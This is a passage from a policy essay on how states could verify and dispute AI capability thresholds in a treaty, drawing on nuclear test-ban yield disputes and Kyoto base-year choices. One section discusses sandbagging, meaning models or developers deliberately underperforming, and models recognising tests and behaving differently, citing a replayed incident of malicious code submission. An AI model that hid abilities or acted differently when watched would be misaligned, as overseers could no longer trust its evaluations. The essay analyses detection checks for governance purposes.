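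|---|---|
| None | 491 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 278 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 182 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 137 kilotons |

### A decade of accusations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force unit that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the government's correction at 0.2 and their own best estimate for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45.

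A low correction catches more real violations but also makes more legal tests look like violations. Van der Vink and Paine blamed the low correction for the US government's repeated accusations from 1981 to 1990. In a 1984 report to Congress, now in the Reagan Library, the administration found a "likely violation" of the limit but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous and allowed no definitive conclusion. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* shows that President Reagan let this finding stand in 1987, although the government was still reviewing how it estimated Soviet yields. According to the OTA, panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times.

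Officials also misdescribed the random error in the measurements. The government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and that a country that cheated couldn't count on the error being in its favor. A 200-kiloton test would have about a one in five chance of measuring 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of three such tests all measuring 150 or less would be under 1 percent.

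The OTA found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons if analysts used a correction below 0.35. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. One would expect this if both countries were obeying the treaty, because about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher. The OTA therefore judged the whole pattern of Soviet testing instead of individual explosions, and concluded that it was consistent with compliance. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had reached the same conclusion.

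This doesn't prove that every Soviet test was legal. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for five large Soviet tests since 1978. They suspected that the rock or small errors in the formula explained the high figure, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Another group, whose results appear in the OTA study, used a correction of 0.35 and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union was complying still disagreed about how large its biggest tests were.

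### Measuring the explosion on site

Reagan wanted to replace distant measurements with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock.

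The Reagan administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons. The OTA thought seismic methods could do just as well if the two sides first calibrated them with explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

The original treaty provided for an exchange of such data, including the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, so the data that might have reassured them wasn't exchanged until June 1988. An exchange in the 1970s might not have settled the matter either, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

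The two governments overcame this problem by measuring explosions together. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They planned one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, and both sides would take measurements at each site.

At the Nevada test in August 1988, CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which on its face was an American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. American officials said the yield was clearly below the limit, and they could have been right, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield as low as 125.

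CORRTEX also required judgment. Van der Vink and Paine noted that, for a test near the limit, a one-meter error in the distance between the bomb and the cable could change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. For an earlier American test of 62 kilotons, the estimates ranged from about 45 to 175 kilotons, depending on which few milliseconds of data the analysts used. They needed experience with similar rock to know which part of the data to trust.

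The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on September 14. In a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the US government said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive. The two countries then negotiated new rules that provided for both seismic and on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments for the treaty's ratification on December 11, 1990.

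Better measurement probably wasn't the only reason. The Cold War was ending, and both governments had become more willing to let foreign scientists onto their test sites. Van der Vink and Paine argued that American officials who opposed a complete test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it requires preparation before the explosion and so can't detect a secret test. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so the two were not neutral. But they quoted a former Pentagon official who had openly described the delaying strategy. A government that doesn't want a further agreement can use the error in any measurement as a reason to wait.

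### Choosing a base year under Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialized country a total emissions allowance for the five years from 2008 to 2012:

allowance = 5 × target percentage × emissions in the base year

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had to cut emissions by 8 percent could emit 5 × 0.92 × 100, or 460 million tonnes, over the five years. If reviewers found that its base-year emissions were actually 95 million tonnes, the allowance would fall to 437 million. The allowances in the UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2008) come from an initial review held about a decade after negotiators agreed on the percentages.

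Most countries used 1990 as their base year under the Kyoto Protocol. The UNFCCC, the UN climate convention that the protocol belongs to, let former communist countries moving to a market economy choose another year or period. Any industrialized country could also choose 1995 as the base year for three groups of industrial gases, so a country that had emitted more of these gases in 1995 than in 1990 could get a larger allowance without changing its percentage target.

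According to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research organization, the convention's members had approved alternative years of 1988 for Poland, 1989 for Romania and 1985–87 for Hungary. The Centre also lists 1989 for Bulgaria, but the European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emission targets of acceding and candidate and other EEA countries* gives 1988. Other former communist countries that had not yet submitted their first national report could still propose a different year, and the protocol's members would decide whether to accept it.

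The choice of base year could matter as much as the size of the cut. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1988 and 90 million in 1990, and agreed to an 8 percent cut. It could emit 92 million tonnes a year if its base year were 1988, slightly more than it emitted in 1990, but only 82.8 million if its base year were 1990. Something like this happened in Bulgaria, where emissions in 1990 were already below their base-year level, according to the European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emission indicators for the acceding and candidate countries*.

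The negotiators made the exception to give formerly communist countries some flexibility. This was reasonable because their economies were already breaking down by 1990, so that year was a poor guide to their normal emissions. But each country had an interest in choosing a year when its emissions were high, and the other states had to decide whether its reasons were good enough.

Russia kept 1990 as its base year, and its target only required it not to exceed that year's level. Its economy shrank so much after the Soviet Union broke up that its emissions fell far below the limit. Ukraine had the same target and a similar collapse. With this target, a country whose emissions averaged 70 percent of their 1990 level would have 30 percent of its allowance left over, which the protocol let it sell to countries over their own limits. Critics called these allowances "hot air" because the sellers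 hadn't done anything to earn them.

The collapse also made the industrialized countries' overall results look better. IEMA's *Developed countries cut GHG emissions but UN calls for more* (2005) reports that their emissions in 2003 were 5.9 percent below the 1990 level. They had agreed to cut emissions by about 5 percent by 2012, so they seemed to have met the target nine years early. Richard Kinley, the acting head of the UN climate secretariat, pointed out that a large part of the reduction had happened in Eastern and Central Europe in the early 1990s. In recent years, the industrialized countries' total emissions had stayed about the same.

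Forecasters didn't foresee how low emissions would remain. According to the European Environment Agency, Hungary's emissions in 2002 were far below its projections for 2010. Hungary had also recalculated its emissions for the base period. A treaty can therefore fix a base year while emissions in that year are still uncertain.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear powers still argued about measurement after they had agreed on a fixed number. Kyoto's members had to measure current emissions, but they also had to choose a baseline year and work out how much each country had emitted in it. That extra work is a point in favor of fixed scores, though two treaties on very different subjects are limited evidence.

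A fixed score would still need the equivalent of a bias correction. In the network case, elicitation alone can move a model's result from 60 networks to 130, so two states that agree to stop development at 124 but don't specify the elicitation can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They could avoid some of these disagreements by testing a few existing models together before the rule takes effect, instead of waiting for ratification to exchange results.

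Kyoto is the closer precedent for a dated baseline. Countries that wanted a large emissions allowance preferred a base year with high emissions. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, twice the "historical" pace could mean about 12 points a year if the baseline period ends in September 2024, or about 28 if it begins then. A state that wants a late halt will likewise prefer the later period. With an undated human baseline, the states could have a similar argument every time they tested a new group of experts.

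The comparison with AI is weakest on checking measurements. A bomb releases the same amount of energy whether or not anyone measures it correctly. Scientists can estimate that energy from seismic waves, the speed of the shock wave or the radioactive material left behind. The radioactive material gives an estimate accurate to about 10 percent, which they can use to correct the other methods. No such independent measurement exists for an AI model's capability. A second test uses different tasks, so if its result disagrees with the first, both could be right about the tasks they cover. Joint testing could get two states to accept the same score, but it would not tell them how dangerous a model with that score is.

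A bomb's yield also doesn't change after the explosion, while better tools can make an existing model more capable. Physics limits how well a state can hide a large nuclear test. Exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity can shrink some of the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70, but the OTA considered it infeasible to secretly build a cavity large enough for a test above 10 kilotons. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how much ability a model or its developer could conceal.

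Emissions are also easier to regulate than AI capabilities because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so countries can add up their emissions and trade allowances. But a developer can't make up for a model that is too good at hacking by training another that is bad at biology.

The OTA could judge Soviet compliance from more than 200 explosions, and the treaty could allow for a slight breach or two each year. An AI halt trigger has to work on the first model that crosses the threshold. Inspectors would have only that model's results, with whatever error they contained, and would have to decide before the developer trained a more capable model.

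## How states could dispute an AI trigger

Suppose two states have signed an agreement based on the network test, and State A announces that a model from State B has reached the level at which development must stop. A's inspectors got the model to solve 131 of the 200 networks, while B's institute tested the same model and got 117. B's developer wants to start training a larger model next month, so B has a strong reason to look for faults in A's result. The faults it can plausibly claim depend on the reference point in the agreement.

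### Objections to a human baseline

If the agreement calls for a halt when a model "matches professional penetration testers", B can start by disputing A's choice of testers. A's 40 testers averaged 62 percent, or 124 networks. B claims that A picked weak ones, recruits 40 of its own, and reports an average of 70 percent, or 140 networks.

Both studies could be accurate. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 15 × √(2/40), about 3.4 points, so chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 8. B's companies may train their testers better. The phrase "professional penetration testers" doesn't specify a country. A mediator who pooled the two groups would get 66 percent, or 132 networks, one more than the model solved.

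B can also object to the test's language. If the simulated companies keep their files and manuals in English, B's testers lose time reading, and B may ask for a version in its own language that uses software common in its own companies. The request is fair, but that version would be a different test and would need its own baseline. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) used SecBench, a bilingual test with nearly 48,000 cybersecurity questions in Chinese and English, but writing exam questions in two languages is much easier than building 200 networks twice.

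B also points out that professionals now use AI tools at work, and that testers with last year's model solve 78 percent. Finally, B argues that a model "matches" experts only when it reaches the top tenth of them, which for A's group means 62 + 1.28 × 15, or about 81 percent.

| Whose performance counts | Networks needed for a halt | Result for a model that solves 131 |
|---|---|---|
| A's testers, average | 124 | Stops |
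| Both states' testers, average | 132 | Continues |
| B's testers, average | 140 | Continues |
| A's testers with last year's model, average | 156 | Continues |
| A's testers, top tenth | 162 | Continues |

B needs to win only one of these arguments. A can make similar arguments in the other direction. The confidence interval for its testers' average extends down to about 57 percent, or 114 networks, so A could claim that even B's own result of 117 shows a match.

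States could dispute even human results that neither government collected. Nine of the hacking tasks that Shanghai AI Lab gave to models came from an online training platform, where between 28 and 86 percent of human users had succeeded, depending on the task. Nobody chose those users, and they may include students as well as professionals. Their success rates also change as more people try the tasks, which is presumably why the lab recorded exactly when it looked them up.

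It would be better for people both states trust to choose the experts. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes scientists from Mila in Canada, the University of California, Berkeley, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. They took part as individuals, so the committee has no authority over any government, but it shows that American and Chinese scientists can work together on AI safety in 2026. A similar panel could choose the country, language, tools and percentile. It would have to do so before either state accused the other, because once A has published its 131, everyone can see which side each choice helps.

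### Objections to a fixed score

If the agreement instead names a fixed score, such as 124 out of 200, the quality of the testers no longer matters, but B might still ask why the number is 124. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that company frameworks often leave the reasons for their thresholds implicit, and a treaty that copied one would have the same problem. However, B signed the agreement, so while its complaint is a reason to amend the number later, it hardly justifies ignoring the agreement now.

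B's more serious complaint is that it has never seen the test. A's inspectors built the networks and kept them secret, so B can't tell whether they resemble real companies' networks or whether A's software counted the successes correctly. Governments already run tests this way. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*, the White House completed a framework in August 2026 that lets companies submit models for the government to review their hacking abilities for up to 30 days, and officials don't plan to release the details. Secrecy affects researchers too. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledged that it had no access to the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the tests Anthropic uses to judge its models. If a halt had depended on that test, China's leading evaluators would have had to take the result on trust.

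If A hands over the networks, B's developer can study them. The states can partly avoid this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files, before testing. After the test, A reveals some of the networks and B checks that they match the fingerprint. Those networks are then useless for later tests, so the states have to keep building new ones.

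Alternatively, each state could build 100 networks. Suppose B's model solves 73 of A's and 58 of B's, for the same total of 131. B says A's networks were too easy, and A says B's were too hard. They can check by running several older models on both sets. If those models also score about 15 points lower on B's networks, the sets differ in difficulty, and the states can adjust for it.

If the older models do equally well on both halves, A has reason to suspect that B's government gave its 100 networks to the developer, who then trained the model to fail on them. Leaked questions normally raise a model's score, but a developer facing a halt wants a low one. Joint construction therefore needs either people from both states present for the whole test or a rule that only networks the other side built count toward a halt.

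B can also claim an ordinary leak, in which A's networks had circulated online and the model had memorized them. If proof of a leak cancels the result, a developer near the threshold has an incentive to find the networks or spread them. The agreement could remove most of that incentive by keeping the developer's training suspended while inspectors repeat the test with new networks.

B's strongest objection is probably about elicitation. A gave the model ten attempts and excellent tools to get 131, while B's institute gave it three attempts and got 117, and neither number is wrong. Shanghai AI Lab's tests show how much such conditions can vary. On one hacking test, it ran each model once on each task, with up to three answers and 30 messages. On another, it allowed five full attempts. It described its biology tests as "low-elicitation" and thought that models might do better with more effort.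 A state that cited the lab's scores in its defense would be relying on tests run with deliberately limited effort.

### When the accuser doubts a low score

A can reverse the elicitation argument and suggest that B's institute got only 117 because the model or its developer may have been hiding something. The states most need to rule out this deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, because it makes a dangerous model look safe. A developer can cause it by training a model to fail at certain tasks. A model might also sandbag without instructions, to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring.

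A model can behave differently during a test only if it recognizes the test. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that some models can recognize tests in laboratory studies and developers' evaluations, and adjust their behavior accordingly. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes replays of a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, and their output more often included statements that they were being tested.

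The result could mean that the newer models are better behaved, or that they behaved well because they noticed the test. The replays measured what the models chose to do, not how well they can hack, so they don't show that any model hid an ability. But they help explain why A might distrust a reassuring result. B could fairly reply that if a low score counts as evidence of hiding, no score could clear its model.

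The states therefore need checks that either side could fail. On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows the answers and deliberately avoids them may do worse than chance. With 400 questions and four options each, guessing gives 100 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. A score of 70 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that average, so the model almost certainly knows some of the answers. But a careful developer would have trained the model to score 100. The method also doesn't work for tests like breaking into networks, where a model can't succeed by guessing.

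The AI Futures Project suggested a more general check for auditors, which is to give the model extra training. Suppose the inspectors train a copy of B's model on 50 practice networks, and its score rises from 117 to 139. A says the training brought out a hidden ability, and B says it taught the model a new one. To test these claims, the inspectors give the same training to an older model of similar size that nobody suspects. If the older model gains only 6 networks, B has to explain the other 16. This wouldn't prove that B's model had a hidden ability, since a stronger model may learn faster from the same examples. The check also requires B to let foreign inspectors retrain its most advanced model, which many governments would refuse on security grounds.

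An agreement can make sandbagging less rewarding even if inspectors can't prove it. If they can't get the access they need for these checks, the agreement could treat the threshold as met. B would then have to choose between opening its developer's records and accepting a halt.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Both forms of reference point appear in one Chinese framework, which Shanghai AI Lab developed with the safety organization Concordia AI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the lab as state-backed. The framework sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning, and the developer should add safeguards and control the model's release. Crossing a red line calls for suspending development, deployment or both until the developer has reduced the risk.

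In July 2025, the lab tested 18 models and found that none had crossed a red line. Its yellow lines for hacking are fixed scores, and those for biology and chemistry are numbers that it built partly from human baselines:

| Subject | A model crosses the yellow line when | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a human hacker | It solves more than 40% of CyBench | Fixed score |
| Hacking alone | It scores above 50% on PACEbench | Fixed score |
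| Fixing biology experiments | Its average error rate falls below 41.3% | Experts' results on two tests |
| Dangerous biology knowledge | Its safety score falls below 55% | One expert result, one assumed expert level, two refusal targets |
| Dangerous chemistry knowledge | Its safety score falls below 51.3% | One expert result, two assumed expert levels, two refusal targets |

CyBench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges, so its line is 16 solved. The best model in 2025, DeepSeek-R1, solved 10. The best model on PACEbench, which had 15 scenarios, came closer to the line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7 percent, getting past a badly configured firewall but not a well-configured one. Getting past each firewall appears to be worth 15 points, so success against the second would have raised its score to 56.7 percent, which is over the line, and the two states in a treaty could end up arguing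 over a single task like this.

The threshold for troubleshooting biology experiments is the experts' average error rate on two tests, BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA. Experts got 38.4 percent right on the first and 79 percent on the second, so their error rates were 61.6 and 21 percent, which average 41.3 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the experts on BioLP-Bench with 45.1 percent but scored only 64.8 percent on ProtocolQA. Its average error rate was therefore about 45 percent, above the experts' average and on the safe side of the threshold. States would have disagreed over which measure to use, with those that wanted to stop o4-mini proposing BioLP-Bench alone and those that wanted to protect it asking for the average.

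The other two biology and chemistry lines are based on weaker evidence. The expert score for dangerous biology knowledge, 60.5 percent, comes from two people who worked for up to a week without outside resources. Every model the lab tested did better, including a small one that scored 73.5 percent. For some other tests, the lab had no human result and provisionally assumed that experts would score 80 percent. It called all of these lines a preliminary reference and said drafters should study the threats in depth before setting more informative ones.

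The lab also mixed knowledge and behavior in its biology safety score, which averages a model's error rates on two knowledge tests and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 83 percent of the dangerous-knowledge questions correctly, far above the experts, but it refused most harmful requests, so its safety score works out at about 57 percent, above the line. Llama 3.1 405B showed about as much knowledge but refused less often on one of the two sets, so its score was about 48 percent, below the line. Like xAI's limits, such a score suits decisions about release better than a halt, because a developer could pass by training its model to refuse more.

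The red line for hacking has no numerical threshold. A model crosses it by becoming able to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. The lab thought existing tests were too limited and unrealistic to establish this, and wanted cybersecurity professionals to make the final judgment. Only crossing a red line can suspend development, so State B could accept every yellow line in the framework and still dispute the halt by asking who the professionals were.

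*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the lab's tests in February. It covered newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and retested five areas: hacking, persuasion, deception, AI research and self-replication. It did not retest biology or chemistry. It also expanded PACEbench to 32 scenarios, from the 15 it had when the lab set its line at 50 percent. A score of 50 percent on the larger test doesn't mean the same thing, so a treaty that used this line would have to name the 2025 version of the test or convert the threshold.

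Anthropic's lower biology threshold, CB-1, is similar in scope but has no score. The two approaches led to similar conclusions in mid-2025. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and two months later Shanghai AI Lab couldn't rule out that most of its 18 models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. In a dispute, anyone with the two tests and access to the model could check an error rate of 41.3 percent, whereas a rival government disputing a CB-1 decision would have to accept Anthropic's judgment or replace it with its own.

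American companies have also added something like yellow lines. In an April 2026 update to its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels", meant to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. Early-warning thresholds are easier to agree on because crossing one has few consequences. Concordia AI has measured American and Chinese models on one numerical scale. According to *10 key insights*, a summary of results from its monitoring platform, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk scores, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in risk followed by declines in hacking. These results favored American models, and Concordia AI, a Chinese organization, might not be willing to publish such results if a high score could shut a Chinese developer down. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that multiple models had crossed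 a key threshold on the platform, but that threshold doesn't trigger a halt.

### Limiting computing power or speed instead

These objections support the more pessimistic view that a treaty can't rely on either a human baseline or a fixed score. States could dispute either one for months. Inspectors also can't test a model until the developer has trained at least part of it, and by then someone could steal it. If the states instead limited something they could count before training, they wouldn't need to agree on how capable the model was.

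Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty of this kind for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. The United States and China would lead it. The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
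- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², there are no restrictions.

Inspectors could enforce this by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and specialized, and which a developer needs by the thousand to train a leading model. They could act before the model is finished. For example, 1,000 chips that each complete 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the upper limit in about 23 days, so inspectors who knew what the chips were doing could stop the training before then.

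States could also dispute a computing limit. B could say that its chips were running an existing model for customers, since the draft allows people to keep using current AI. It could also divide one large training project into several that each stay below the limit. But inspectors can check such claims against chip counts and records of use, without needing experts or secret questions.

Critics usually reply that computing power tracks capability imperfectly. Scher and colleagues concede much of this, writing that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities and that they chose a low limit for that reason. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale. Many developers would have to stop work that poses no great danger.

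The opposite error grows over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same computing power. If algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, the average Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 16 months. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that advances toward superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. Enforcing that ban is much harder than counting chips, because a few people can do such research with little equipment. The plan includes interviews and protection for whistleblowers, but disputes about what a researcher was working on could be as bitter as those about test scores.

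Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will didn't exist. It still doesn't in Washington or at the leading companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. His November essay proposes legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The fifth principle is pacing the development of the most advanced models. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

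One way to enforce a speed limit is a waiting period. Suppose a developer must wait a year between training runs, and each run may use at most twice the computing power of the last. Over two years, computing power per run could grow fourfold, compared with almost eighteenfold at the 4.2-fold annual rate that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024. Inspectors would mainly have to check dates and quantities. B could still argue that its new model was only an update of the old one, so the rule would have to define a new run by the computing power it used.

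A waiting period has the same main weakness as a computing limit, because a developer can comply with either and still produce a dangerous model. It is more useful alongside a capability trigger than in place of one. If B's developer couldn't start its next model for six months anyway, the states would have time to repeat the network test, look for sandbagging and settle the dispute before a larger model existed. The states can also use computing limits to decide which models they must test.

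### Testing the experts once and fixing the score

The states could also combine the two forms of capability trigger. They would jointly test human experts once, before the agreement took effect, and write the result into an annex as a fixed score. They would then revise the annex on a schedule.

For the network test, a joint panel recruits 20 penetration testers from each state and gives them equal pay, materials in both languages and the tools of a stated year. The testers average 66 percent. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 61 percent, and the panel uses that figure because it considers a late halt worse than an early one. The annex sets the threshold at 122 networks and specifies the test version, the number of attempts and the budget per attempt. Each tester spends a day on each of 20 networks, so the study takes 800 working days.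 At $1,000 a day, that would be $800,000, which is little compared with the cost of a halt.

Parts of this design already exist. METR's template and Shanghai AI Lab's 41.3 percent line both use experts' scores to set fixed numbers, but in each case a single company or laboratory sets the number, using results that other researchers collected. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes closed-door sessions in which diplomats discussed how states could establish measurable, enforceable red-line thresholds. A treaty annex based on a joint study of experts is an inference from these examples. American and Soviet scientists' joint measurement of explosions in 1988 gives the idea some support.

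The annex would handle objections to a human baseline well. Once both states have approved the testers, their languages, their tools and the percentile, B can't reopen those questions when its model gets a high score. The negotiators wouldn't be entirely impartial, because each government has some idea of whose models are better at hacking, and the one with the better models would probably press for a higher percentile. But they would be bargaining over future models with uncertain abilities, which is easier than bargaining over a model that a company has already paid for.

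The objections to a fixed score would remain. With a threshold of 122, the joint study of experts hasn't settled the original dispute, because A's result of 131 requires a halt and B's result of 117 doesn't. The states also need a rule for combining the two measurements of the model.

The rule could count a network as solved if either team got the model to take it over. Averaging the two teams' scores would be a mistake, because a takeover proves the model's ability if both sides can check the record, while a failure may only mean that the testers used poor tools or that the model was holding back. The teams succeeded on 131 and 117 networks, so if 109 of those were the same, the total is 131 + 117 − 109, or 139. Adding more teams would raise the total, so the annex should fix how many take part, and the panel should try the procedure on older models before choosing the threshold.

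Revising the number lets the states reopen some of the bargaining. If the annex changes only when both states agree, B can block a lower number and A can block a higher one. When they disagree, the old number should stay in force, and any revision should apply only to models that inspectors test afterward. Otherwise B could delay a halt until the next review and try to negotiate a way to avoid it. The panel should raise the number only on evidence that real companies have become harder to break into, not merely because testers have improved.

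This design suits hacking better than biology, because penetration testers are fairly common and simulated networks contain few secrets. For biological weapons, a realistic joint test could require each state to show the other's scientists dangerous methods, or to reveal how much its own specialists know. The states would probably have to use safer substitutes such as BioLP-Bench, and set the threshold low to allow for the difference between the substitute and real weapons work.

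The agreement also has to discourage false accusations, since A could challenge B repeatedly to delay it. The agreement could require A to suspend training of its own comparable models whenever it challenges B's. If the joint test took 30 days, A would lose as much training time as B, so it would have little reason to make an accusation it didn't believe. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could give the two governments a place to start such talks.
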